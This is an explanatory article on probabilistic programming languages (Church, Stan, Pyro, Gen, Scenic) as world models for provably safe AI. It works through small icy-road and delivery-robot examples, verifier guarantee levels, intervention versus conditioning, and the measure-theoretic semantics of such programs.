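# Probabilistic programming languages as representations of world models

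## What is a probabilistic program, and what would a safety proof need from it?

A probabilistic program is a computer program that makes random choices and that users can condition on observed data, so that the code defines a probability distribution. People write such programs to describe how a process might have produced their data. Separate software, called an inference engine, works out what the program implies given the data. Since 2024, some AI safety researchers have also proposed using these programs as world models. A world model in this sense is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its environment, and one could use it to prove that the system is safe.

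Staton's Oxford lecture slides, *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, list models of Covid-19, the Large Hadron Collider and human cognition among the existing uses. They begin with the example of estimating a candidate's chance of winning an election after a poll of 100 voters puts that candidate ahead 51 to 49. The program draws the candidate's vote share uniformly between 0 and 1, draws 100 voters who each back the candidate with that probability, and returns whether the share exceeds one half. The simplest inference engine runs this program millions of times, discards every run whose poll does not come out 51 to 49, and calculates the fraction of the remaining runs in which the candidate wins, which is 0.58. Only about one run in 101 is kept, which is one reason people have put so much work into better engines.

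A probabilistic program is ordinary code with two extra operations, which *Maximum a Posteriori Estimation by Search in Probabilistic Programs* (2015) defines as drawing random values and conditioning computed values on probability distributions. Languages such as Church, Stan, Pyro and Gen support both, but differ in how much ordinary code they allow around them.

### Two small programs

A robot has to cross a road that may be icy, and its ice sensor has just given a warning. In Program A below, `flip(p)` returns true with probability p.

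```
ice = flip(0.2)
observe(warning, flip(0.8 if ice else 0.1))
collide = flip(0.1 if ice else 0.01)
return collide
```

Without the `observe` line, the program defines the prior, the distribution before any data arrive. Under this prior, ice is present with probability 0.2, and the robot collides with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028.

The `observe` line gives each run a weight that reflects how well the run explains the warning. The weight is 0.8 if the road is icy and 0.1 if it is dry. The line makes no random choice itself. A trace is the list of random choices made in one run, and Program A has only four possible traces.

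| Trace | Prior probability | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice, collision | 0.020 | 0.8 | 0.0160 |
| ice, no collision | 0.180 | 0.8 | 0.1440 |
| dry, collision | 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 |
| dry, no collision | 0.792 | 0.1 | 0.0792 |

The last column adds up to 0.24. This total is the normalising constant, Z, and in Program A it is also the probability that the sensor warns at all. Dividing each product by Z gives the posterior, the distribution after conditioning on the data. The probability of ice rises from 0.2 to 0.16/0.24, or two thirds, and the probability of a collision rises from 0.028 to 0.0168/0.24 = 0.07. For any event E, the rule is

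$$P(E \mid \text{data}) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t \in E} \text{prior}(t)\,\text{weight}(t), \qquad Z = \sum_{t} \text{prior}(t)\,\text{weight}(t),$$

with integrals in place of sums when the program draws real numbers.

A weight need not be a probability. *Semantics for probabilistic programming* (2016) gives an example where a choice with prior probability 0.25 gets weight 5 and its alternative gets weight 2. Z is then 2.75, and the posterior probability of the first choice is 1.25/2.75, or about 0.45. The weights can exceed 1 because the datum is a real number, which makes each weight a probability density. A weight of 0 rejects the run, as happened to some runs in the poll.

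Program B contains a loop in which a robot attempts a delivery. Each attempt crashes with probability 0.01, succeeds with probability 0.5, and otherwise the robot tries again.

```
attempt():
    outcome = choose(crash: 0.01, deliver: 0.5, retry: 0.49)
    if outcome == retry: return attempt()
    return outcome
```

Nobody can list all the traces, because there are infinitely many. But a robot that retries is back where it started, so the probability p of ever crashing satisfies p = 0.01 + 0.49p, which gives p = 0.01/0.51 = 1/51, or about 0.0196. An engineer who certified only a single attempt, with its crash risk of 0.01, would understate the risk over the whole job by nearly half.

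### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) groups several research agendas under one definition, in which a guaranteed-safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. The world model describes the environment. The safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that shows, with evidence others can check, how far the system meets the specification in the world model.

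Program A illustrates this. Suppose the robot can cross or wait, and cannot collide while waiting. If the specification caps the collision probability at 0.02, the verifier only has to calculate that probability and compare it with the cap. A robot that always crosses has a collision probability of 0.028 and fails. A robot that waits whenever the sensor warns can collide only when the sensor is silent, so its collision probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0112, and it passes.

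The formal definition in the paper's appendix has the same structure. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over observations and next states. It returns a set because choosing a single distribution may require more knowledge than anyone has. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the number falls in a permissible range.

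In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, Dalrymple (2024) argues that proving physical safety requires a model of the environment. Some properties concern only a system's inputs and outputs, but physical safety also depends on where the system acts. For example, the output "cross" is fairly harmless on a dry road and ten times as dangerous on ice. Because the whole safety certificate depends on the model, Dalrymple wants teams of humans to audit the model, using a modelling language that people can understand and formal methods can handle.

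Dalrymple and colleagues call probabilistic programs a promising formalism for world modelling because a single program can combine uncertainty, symbolic code and learned components. Language models can also write them, and the programs may be readable by default if those models learned from human-written code. For self-driving cars, they point to Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes. Staton is a little less enthusiastic, listing probabilistic languages as "one good candidate" for a model that should be interpretable and cover both physics and psychology, and raising the awkward question of who writes it.

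The paper grades world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 has no model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models, and at level 4, the model has been formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues put programs written by language models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on the audit. They put hand-written models at 4 or 5, which is hard to reconcile with their definitions. Program A, if hand-written and carefully reviewed, looks like level 3, since nobody has derived its 0.2 from physics.

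Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by noting that a model can represent its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They argue that an AI system can carry out dangerous plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough to model, and that every other safety strategy also relies on assumptions about the world. The argument from dangerous plans seems limited, because it shows only that a sufficiently accurate model could exist, perhaps inside a neural network, and leaves open whether anyone could write it as code that a human can audit. The paper concedes that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

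Interest in the idea has continued through several changes of plan. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction, but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, and Staton leads one of the projects. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme dropped its machine-learning strand because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The money went into tools for modelling and proof. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann does not commit to a single modelling language, but wants a common foundation that can host differential equations, Markov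 processes, probabilistic graphical models and others. Probabilistic programs are therefore still a candidate, but nobody has settled on them.

### How strong a guarantee?

Verifiers get a scale of their own, from 0 to 10. Levels 0 to 5 run from no quantitative guarantee through various kinds of testing. The rest are where probabilistic inference enters:

- Level 6: probabilistic inference that converges in the limit, so that a verifier running forever would eventually cover every possible input.
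- Level 7: the same, plus a search that uses the system's internal states to look first where trouble is likely.
- Level 8: the same again, plus a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run.
- Level 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including the case of a proof that this probability is 0.
- Level 10: a level 9 bound whose proof is short enough for humans to read and check.

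Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. They admitted in 2024 that reaching those levels took a great deal of specialised labour, even for simple properties of software. It now takes less. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, its AI model, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. However, compiled code already has an exact description, whereas someone would have to write one for an icy road before proving anything about it.

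Behind the levels lie three kinds of guarantee, and Program B shows how they differ. Suppose that nobody had noticed the equation for p.

Computing a guaranteed bound, an interval that provably contains the true probability, is level 9 work and does not rely on sampling. Adding up the crash probabilities over the loop's first ten attempts gives just above 0.0195. The probability that the robot is still trying after ten attempts is 0.49¹⁰, about 0.0008. Even if every one of those remaining runs ended in a crash, the total would stay below 0.0204, so the true probability lies between 0.0195 and 0.0204. Including more attempts would narrow this interval.

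A statistical bound is based on random samples, so it contains the true probability only with a stated confidence. An engineer who runs Program B 1,000 times and counts 20 crashes can report, with 95% confidence, a crash probability between about 0.012 and 0.031. Up to one in twenty such experiments will produce an interval that misses the true probability. The closest level on the verifier scale is Level 8, which also quantifies what a finite run leaves unknown, but no level is specifically for statistical bounds.

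An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that an estimate converges to the true value as computation grows without limit. It does not bound the error after any finite amount of computation. Sequential Monte Carlo, which moves, weights and resamples many partial runs of a program, has such a guarantee. The convergence theorem holds whether the estimate after an hour of computing is correct to three digits or misses a rare kind of crash entirely.

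The 2024 proposal is not quite consistent about whether an asymptotic guarantee is good enough. Its definition of a guaranteed-safe system accepts one, but its discussion of verifiers puts bare convergence at level 6, two levels below where strong guarantees start. Dalrymple widened the British programme's target to levels 7 to 9, which includes merely asymptotic estimates as long as they incorporate adversarial training. The 2024 proposal also recommends sequential Monte Carlo for learning world models from data with probabilistic programming. A model learned that way may be badly wrong after any finite amount of computation, even if the verifier that later uses it is flawless.

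### What the proof leaves to trust

Anyone who accepts a proof built on a probabilistic program trusts the program's meaning, the computed answer, the software and the model's fit to reality, any one of which can fail even when the other three hold.

Meaning is the requirement people are most likely to skip. In a modified version of Program B, a robot that would have retried instead freezes in the middle of the road forever. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2022) defines the weight of a run that never terminates as 0. The runs that do terminate have a total weight of 0.51, so the normalised probability of a crash is 0.01/0.51, or 1/51. This is the same answer as for the original program, although 49% of the robots are now stuck in the road. It is the probability of a crash among runs that finish, and a safety engineer who did not know about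 that condition would badly misread it.

A table gives the computed answer for Program A and one equation gives it for Program B, but a realistic model has far too many traces for either method. The inference engine then approximates the answer, and the reader needs to know whether that approximation comes with a guaranteed bound, a statistical bound, or only a guarantee that holds in the limit.

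Even a sound method can give wrong results if the software has bugs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. This helps when the verifier produces a proof, but an estimate from sampling comes without one, so its user has to trust the whole engine, including the random number generator.

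The last requirement is that the program matches reality. If the road is icy 40% of the time instead of 20%, the robot's prior collision probability is 0.046, not 0.028, even though the derivation of 0.028 contains no mistakes. Ammann expects this requirement to matter more as machines take over the search for proofs, because trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which in Program A are a few numbers that somebody typed in.

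## How do Church, Stan, Pyro and Gen describe an environment?

Any of these four languages can describe the icy road of Program A in about a dozen lines. They differ in which random choices they allow and in how much of the inference the programmer has to set up by hand. Both differences matter when auditing a world model, because the parts set up by hand can also contain mistakes.

### Church

Church came out of a computational cognitive science group at MIT in 2008. It extends Lisp, an old family of languages whose programs consist of nested lists in parentheses. Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012), in *Church*, the online version of the paper that introduced the language, define its meaning through sampling. Running an expression draws one sample from a process, and running a query draws one sample that satisfies a condition. Program A becomes:

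```
(lex-query
  '((ice     (flip 0.2))
    (warning (flip (if ice 0.8 0.1)))
    (collide (flip (if ice 0.1 0.01))))
  'collide
  'warning)
```

The definitions come first, then the quantity to report, then the condition. Repeated runs return true 7% of the time, which is the posterior collision probability.

Church is a universal language, meaning that it has general recursion and can express any computable generative process, so the loop in Program B is no trouble. However, Goodman and colleagues leave a query undefined unless the model and the condition both halt with probability 1. The variant of Program B in which robots freeze in the road therefore has no answer in Church, which seems better than a misleading 1/51. (In practice, a simple sampler would just hang.)

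The language's most distinctive feature is the memoised random function, which remembers its own answers. Two ordinary coin flips agree half the time, but two calls to a memoised flip always agree. This lets a program describe lasting facts about a world:

```
(define icy (mem (lambda (road) (flip 0.2))))
```

The first time a program checks whether a given road is icy, `mem` stores the result of a random draw and returns it for the rest of the run, so the programmer doesn't have to list the roads in advance. Goodman and colleagues use `mem` to infer from wet grass whether it rained or a sprinkler came on. If the programmer replaces the fixed probability of rain with an unknown one, the same query also infers that probability from observations of other days. A looser version of `mem` sometimes reuses an old answer and sometimes draws a new one, so a program can sort days into types without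 a preset number of types.

The simplest inference engine for Church discards runs, as in the poll example, and is written in a few lines of Church. The paper's faster engine keeps the trace of one run, changes a single random choice, recomputes whatever depends on it, and accepts or rejects the change according to how probable the new trace is. Goodman and colleagues admitted that even this was too slow for typical machine learning. The languages descended from Church have also given up inference speed in exchange for universality.

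Church's descendants now seem to matter more than Church itself. *Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming* (2022) lists Anglican, WebPPL, BayesDB and Turing among them, and describes its own system, LazyPPL, as a variation on Church with a type system and a worked-out semantics. Staton presents LazyPPL in the same slides that make the case for probabilistic programs in AI safety.

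### Stan

Stan is far more restrictive. Statisticians use it in fields from social science to drug development. Its developers, who include Andrew Gelman and Bob Carpenter, first released it in 2012, and version 2.40 came out in September 2026. A Stan program declares its data and its unknown parameters, then computes the logarithm of the product of the prior density and the weight for any setting of those parameters. Stan's default engine, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, explores the parameters by following the slope of this logarithm.

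A true-or-false variable has no slope. Stan's parameters therefore have to be continuous, and the program must settle how many there are before inference starts. Program A's `ice` is not allowed as a parameter, so the author has to remove it by adding up the icy and dry cases. Suppose the engineer is also unsure how often the road is icy, and replaces the 0.2 with an unknown frequency r whose prior average is 0.2:

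```
data {
  int<lower=0, upper=1> warning;
}
parameters {
  real<lower=0, upper=1> r;
}
model {
  r ~ beta(2, 8);
  target += log_sum_exp(
    log(r)     + bernoulli_lpmf(warning | 0.8),   // icy
    log(1 - r) + bernoulli_lpmf(warning | 0.1));  // dry
}
```

The `target` line adds the logarithm of the probability of a warning at a given r, which is

$$P(\text{warning} \mid r) = 0.8\,r + 0.1\,(1 - r).$$

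Averaging 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r) over the prior gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24, the same normalising constant as before. To recover the probability of ice, the programmer computes 0.8r / (0.8r + 0.1(1 − r)) for each value of r that Stan samples. These values again average two thirds.

Here the sum has two terms. With twenty linked yes-or-no unknowns, it could have over a million, unless the author finds structure that shortens the calculation. Anyone auditing the program also has to check the sum. If the author swaps the 0.8 and the 0.1 throughout, Stan will run without reporting an error and give the probability of ice as 3% instead of 67%.

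### Pyro

Pyro began at Uber. Bingham and colleagues (2018), in *Pyro*, describe a language built into Python on top of PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. The model is an ordinary Python function in which every random choice has a name:

```
def crossing():
    ice = pyro.sample("ice", Bernoulli(0.2))
    pyro.sample("warning", Bernoulli(0.8 if ice else 0.1))
    pyro.sample("collide", Bernoulli(0.1 if ice else 0.01))

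seen = pyro.condition(crossing, data={"warning": tensor(1.0)})
```

The last line attaches the data by matching the name `warning`. *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2018) contrasts this with Stan, where the user supplies the data when inference starts. It also notes that adding a language layer on top of PyTorch and Python can complicate the code.

For its main inference method, called variational inference, Pyro pairs the model with a second program, the guide. The guide makes the same unobserved choices as the model, but with adjustable probabilities:

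```
def guide():
    q = pyro.param("q", tensor(0.5), constraint=unit_interval)
    ice = pyro.sample("ice", Bernoulli(q))
    pyro.sample("collide", Bernoulli(0.1 if ice else 0.01))
```

The engine adjusts q to bring the guide's distribution as close as possible to the posterior. In this example, they match exactly at q = 2/3. A guide for a realistic model usually cannot match the posterior exactly, so the choices made in writing the guide limit how accurate the answer can be.

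The model and the guide can both contain neural networks, as they do in Bingham and colleagues' demonstration, so Pyro is well suited to world models that are partly learned. The related language NumPyro replaces PyTorch with JAX, a library that compiles numerical Python code for fast hardware. *GenSBI* (2026) describes NumPyro as widely adopted in physics and statistics.

### Gen

Gen, which an MIT group published in 2019, is embedded in the scientific language Julia. Program A looks much as it does in Pyro:

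```
@gen function crossing()
    ice     ~ bernoulli(0.2)
    warning ~ bernoulli(ice ? 0.8 : 0.1)
    collide ~ bernoulli(ice ? 0.1 : 0.01)
end
```

Gen introduced a small set of operations that every model supports. A user can run a model and get its trace, run it with some choices fixed and get a weight, or change a few choices in an existing trace and get the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Users build their own inference algorithms from these operations.

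For example, suppose the warning is fixed and the current trace has a dry road and no collision. The user proposes switching the road to icy. Gen computes the ratio 0.1440/0.0792, or about 1.8, from the products in Program A's table. Under the standard rule, the sampler accepts any switch that raises the probability, and accepts the reverse switch, from icy to dry, with probability 0.0792/0.1440, or 0.55. Over many steps, it visits icy and dry roads in the right proportions for crossings without a collision.

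But if this is the user's only move, the sampler never reaches a trace with a collision and gives a collision probability of 0 instead of 0.07. The algorithm also needs a move that switches `collide`. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) calls programmable inference Gen's biggest strength but a challenge for beginners, and notes that Gen had no fully automated version of sequential Monte Carlo. GenJAX implements Gen's design in JAX. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (2024) came with a GenJAX module that lets users program variational methods in a similar way.

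### Three models of real environments

Scenic is the language that Dalrymple and colleagues point to for self-driving cars, though it can describe other physical scenes too. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, give a short program for a car that brakes for pedestrians. In the notation of Program A, it amounts to this:

```
threshold = uniform(4, 7)        # metres, drawn once
at every time step:
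    if nearest_pedestrian < threshold:
        brake(normal(0.8, 0.02)) # drawn afresh, kept within 0.5 to 1
    else:
        throttle(0.5)
```

Each simulated car therefore has a fixed level of caution but slightly unsteady pedal control. A Scenic program can also include requirements, which work like observations because Scenic discards any run that breaks one. Some requirements apply by default, such as the rule that no two objects overlap.

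A person can check a program like this in a few minutes, but the program is only part of the world model. Scenic specifies only the initial scene and what the road users do at each step, while a separate driving simulator computes how the cars move and what the cameras record.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and others, 2020) describes a Scenic program in which a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian steps out, hesitates and walks on. The program drew three numbers at random: when the pedestrian started (after 7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres), and how long they paused (1 to 3 seconds). In 2% of 1,294 simulated runs, the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which counted as unsafe.

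The team then repeated seven of the simulated cases on a test track with a real car and a dummy. The simulator had predicted that eight of the track runs would be unsafe, and five were, including one that ended in a collision. Of the 15 runs predicted to be safe, 14 were safe. In the other, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Simulating cases first is a good way to choose track tests, but the team concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

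*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) has since come close to implementing the guaranteed-safe scheme. It uses a Scenic program as part of the world model, a formal contract as the specification, and a mixture of simulation and machine-checked proof as the verifier. For a simplified emergency braking system, eight hours of simulation showed that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. Testing the whole system as a black box for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%. The improvement comes from assuming that the sensors perform as their manufacturers promise, which covers 35% of the scenes and leaves all the testing time for the rest. The higher bound is therefore valid only if those promises are true. Scenic is still in use. *ScenicRules* (2026) builds a driving benchmark on it, and *VAST* (2026) chose it as the most suitable mature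 language for its purpose.

*NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) models seismic events across the whole Earth. Monitors of the nuclear test ban treaty have to identify earthquakes and explosions from the thousands of signals that a global network of stations picks up each day, as many as 90% of which are false. The model describes how events arise (4.6 an hour on average, with each step up in magnitude ten times rarer), how waves travel, and how stations detect events, miss them or register false signals. It puts 99.9% of the probability for an event's location near past events and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over the globe, because someone might test a bomb where no seismic event has been recorded. That assumption is written in one line of the model, where an auditor can find and dispute it.

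NET-VISA found 88.5% of the 832 events in a week of data, while the system then in use found 69.7%. NET-VISA therefore missed about 60% fewer events. Analysts have used its output alongside the old system's since 2018. One of the model's false assumptions is that events occur independently, which isn't true of aftershocks. It still did well on the aftershocks of Japan's 2011 earthquake.

Nobody knows in advance how many seismic events there were, so the model does not fit Stan's fixed list of parameters. Arora's *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* calls it an open-universe model for this reason. A universal language could express the model, but the team designed a search for this problem, with moves that create, adjust and delete events. The search returns only the most likely explanation it finds, but a safety proof would also need the probabilities of the alternatives.

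Particle physicists already have trusted simulators that nobody wants to rewrite. *Etalumis* (2019) connects an inference engine to one of these, Sherpa, which simulates particle collisions. Sherpa gets its random numbers from the engine, so the engine can record and steer every random choice without anyone translating the physics into a new language. The project trained a neural network on 1,024 nodes of a supercomputer to propose likely choices for a given detector reading. The same method could turn other simulators into world models, although an auditor would still have to read the simulator's code.

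### Observing an action and taking it

NET-VISA only has to infer earthquakes from observations, because it does not cause them. An AI system acts on its environment, so its world model has to predict the effects of those actions. Taking an action is an intervention, and conditioning on the action as though it were observed data can give the wrong answer.

Suppose a human operator has been deciding when the robot crosses the road. The operator can see ice, and seldom sends the robot out on it:

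```
ice = flip(0.2)
cross = flip(0.1 if ice else 0.9)
collide = cross and flip(0.1 if ice else 0.01)
```

An engineer wants to replace the operator with an AI system that always crosses, and asks for the probability of a collision given a crossing. Adding the line `observe(cross, true)` gives

$$P(\text{collide} \mid \text{cross}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.01}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.0092}{0.74} \approx 0.012.$$

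This is well under the specification's cap of 0.02, but it describes the operator's crossings, of which fewer than 3% were on ice. The AI system will cross whether or not the road is icy. To model that, the engineer has to replace the second line with `cross = true`, which removes the link from ice to crossing. $P(\text{collide} \mid do(\text{cross}))$ is then 0.028, the same as under Program A's prior. This is over the cap, so the system fails.

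Both calculations are correct, and a verifier that received the first query would have certified an unsafe robot.

Conditioning on an action and taking it give the same answer when nothing else in the model influences the action. Goodman and colleagues rely on this in a small Church game, where a player tries to get past position 5 and going on a red light risks a return to the start. Their program chooses each action by flipping a fair coin, whatever the light, then conditions on winning and reports the first action. The resulting player runs fewer red lights as it nears the goal, when it has more progress to lose.

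In all four languages, a programmer can make the action an input to the program, which is also how Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model. Scenic works this way in effect, since the driving software under test sends its own commands to the simulator. Pyro and NumPyro also have a `do` operation that overrides the value of a named choice without treating the new value as evidence. ChiRho, an extension of Pyro for causal reasoning, can run the original and altered worlds side by side with the same underlying chance events, so a user can check whether a particular collision would still have happened if the robot had waited.

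None of these tools can detect whether a program reverses cause and effect. Someone could write the operator's program backwards, drawing `cross` first with probability 0.74 and then drawing `ice` with probability 0.027 after a crossing and 0.69 otherwise. Both versions give every combination of ice, crossing and collision the same probability, so no amount of data from the operator's days could distinguish them. But setting `cross = true` in the backwards version gives a collision probability of 0.012, so the unsafe robot passes. To catch the mistake, someone would have to know that ice affects whether the operator crosses, not the reverse.

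## What does a probabilistic program mean mathematically?

A proof that a robot collides with probability at most 0.02 requires that probability to be a definite number. If it were whatever the inference engine printed, switching engines could change whether the robot counts as safe. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* gives an example of engines disagreeing. A lost pedestrian starts between 0 and 3 km from home and walks random distances of up to 1 km, in either direction along a road, until they arrive. Their step counter then reads 1.1 km, with an error of about 0.1 km. The task is to infer how far from home they started. Two standard engines, one in Pyro and one in Anglican, give clearly different answers. Pyro's is wrong, but showing that requires a correct answer defined independently of both engines.

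A formal semantics provides the right answer. It assigns a mathematical object to each program, using only the program's text.

### Programs as transformers of distributions

In Kozen's *Semantics of probabilistic programs* (1981), a program is a function that takes a distribution over inputs and returns a distribution over outputs. *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming* (Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen, 2020) is a modern introduction in which the distributions are over the possible states of the computer's memory.

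In Program B, the robot is certain to be at the depot at the start. Each attempt moves some of the probability to "crashed" and "delivered" and leaves the rest at the depot, so the probabilities of "crashed" and "delivered" approach 1/51 and 50/51. In the version where the robot freezes instead of retrying, the output adds up to only 0.51, which shows that some runs never stop, but normalising the output would hide this.

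When two programs run in sequence, the output distribution of the first becomes the input to the second. We can therefore work out the meaning of a long program from the meanings of its lines, and reuse a proof about one part when another part changes.

Describing programs that draw real numbers mathematically requires measures. A measure assigns sizes to sets so that the size of a union of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their sizes, even for an infinite sequence of sets. Length, area and probability are measures. Staton's *Probabilistic Programs as Measures* gives the example of a dart that always lands somewhere but has zero chance of hitting any exact point, so probabilities have to be assigned to regions. Some very strange sets cannot be given a size. The sets that can are called measurable, and they include any that an engineer is likely to write down.

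Some programs have no density function, so their meaning has to be given by a measure, even though a density would be simpler. Dahlqvist and colleagues describe a program that builds a number between 0 and 1 by flipping a fair coin to choose 0 or 2 for each base-3 digit. The resulting distribution gives every individual number probability zero and has no density.

A kernel is a measure that depends on an input. In Program A, `flip(0.1 if ice else 0.01)` is a kernel, because it puts probability 0.1 on a collision if the road is icy and 0.01 if it is dry. Running kernel k and then kernel ℓ gives

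$$(k \text{ then } \ell)(x, U) = \int \ell(y, U)\, k(x, dy),$$

which averages ℓ over the intermediate results y that k produces.

Kozen's semantics follows the whole distribution through the program. A trace semantics follows individual runs and adds them up. It treats every random choice as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, from which the program can construct any other distribution. Once the list s of these numbers is fixed, the program has no randomness left, so it has one result and one weight. The mass that program P puts on a set U is the integral of the weight over all traces whose result lies in U:

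$$[\![P]\!](U) = \int_{\{s \,:\, \text{result}(s) \in U\}} \text{weight}(s)\, ds, \qquad Z = [\![P]\!](\text{all results}).$$

The posterior probability of U is this mass divided by Z. In Program A, a trace is now a point in a square. Collisions on ice occupy an area of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 with weight 0.8, and collisions on a dry road occupy 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 with weight 0.1. The weighted areas add up to 0.0168, as before. When runs draw different numbers of random values, as the pedestrian's do, the integral adds up lengths for traces with one value, areas for traces with two, and so on.

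Programs with different traces can have the same meaning. In Staton's example, two programs each draw x uniformly from [0, 1]. One returns whether x is less than 2/7, and the other returns whether x is greater than 5/7. They disagree for many values of x, but both return true with probability 2/7. A safety proof depends only on this measure over outputs.

A probabilistic program can have a precise mathematical meaning that no algorithm can compute. Staton describes a program that tosses a coin until it lands heads, counts the tosses, and conditions on some other computation stopping after exactly that many steps. The normalizing constant Z is positive if the other computation ever stops and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every computation, whether it stops, so no verifier can decide, for every program, whether it has a posterior.

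### Weights with no upper limit

Many languages have a `score(r)` command that multiplies a run's weight by any non-negative number r, so it can replace `observe`. But if weights have no upper limit, Z can be infinite.

In Staton's example, an astronomer measures the distance between two stars with a device that becomes exponentially more precise until it breaks down. The prior density of a breakdown at time t is $e^{-t}$. If the final reading exactly equals the true distance, the weight is $e^{t}$. The product is 1 for every t, so Z is infinite and no posterior exists. Any other reading would give a finite Z. A complete program is unlikely to hit this case, but infinite measures are useful inside larger programs, where later weights can make the total finite.

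A semantics therefore has to allow some infinite measures. The textbook choice, σ-finite measures, is too restrictive. A measure is σ-finite if the space can be split into a sequence of pieces that each have finite mass. But a program that runs the astronomer's model and returns only the word "done" puts infinite mass on a single result, which can't be split.

Staton's *Commutative semantics for probabilistic programming* (2017) uses s-finite kernels instead. A kernel is finite if one fixed number bounds its total mass for every input, and it is s-finite if it is a sum of a sequence of finite kernels:

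$$k = k_1 + k_2 + k_3 + \cdots$$

The infinite mass on "done" is s-finite because it is the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ⋯. Multiplying an s-finite kernel by an unbounded weight also gives an s-finite kernel, because the weight can be split into parts no greater than 1, as 2.5 splits into 1 + 1 + 0.5. Running one s-finite kernel after another gives an s-finite kernel too, so every combination of sampling, scoring and sequencing is s-finite. Vákár and Ong (2018), in *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels*, agree with Staton that these kernels are exactly what programs denote, as long as the programs do not use functions as values. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) uses the same rules in its proofs about automatically written programs.

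Staton's main theorem, commutativity, is that swapping two statements doesn't change a program's meaning if neither uses the other's result. In Program A, the warning and the collision both depend on `ice` but not on each other, so either line can come first. An engine can therefore process observations earlier, to drop runs that fit them poorly sooner, without invalidating a proof about the original program.

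For measures in general, changing the order of two draws can change the result. Staton imagines a language with a command for the counting measure, which gives every real number a mass of 1. A program draws r uniformly between 0 and 1, then draws s from the counting measure, and returns whether they are equal. Exactly one s equals each r, so "true" gets a mass of 1. If s is drawn first, a uniform r equals any given s with probability 0, so "true" gets a mass of 0. The counting measure on the real numbers is not s-finite, and no program in Staton's own language can produce it.

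### Functions as values

Church and its descendants also let programs draw random functions. *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example program that draws a straight line with a random slope and intercept, conditions on five noisy points, and returns the line as a function. A world model might represent a road's friction in the same way, as a random function of position.

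Ordinary measure theory has trouble with programs that draw functions at random. In 1961, Robert Aumann proved that function application is not measurable for functions from real numbers to real numbers, whichever sets of these functions are chosen as the measurable ones. So if a program draws a function f and a number r, the theory cannot guarantee that an event such as f(r) > 0 has a probability.

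Heunen and colleagues get around this by starting from random values rather than sets. A quasi-Borel space is a set X with a collection M of functions from the real numbers to X. These functions are the allowed ways of turning a random real number into a random element of X, and they have to satisfy three conditions:

- M contains every constant function.
- If α is in M and f is a measurable function from the real numbers to themselves, then applying f and then α is also in M.
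- If someone cuts the real line into a sequence of measurable pieces and uses a different member of M on each, the combined function is in M.

A probability distribution on X is then a pair (α, μ), which is sampled by drawing a real number from μ and applying α to it. For a space of functions, α is allowed if the map that takes a random number r and an input x to the output α(r)(x) is well behaved. The random line is allowed because its height at x is the slope times x plus the intercept. Applying a function to an input is always legitimate in this setting, which Aumann showed to be impossible in the old one.

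*Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) notes that the two theories agree on the real numbers and other standard spaces, so Program A's collision probability is still 0.07. *Quasi-Measurable Spaces* (2021) generalises the idea by dropping the third condition.

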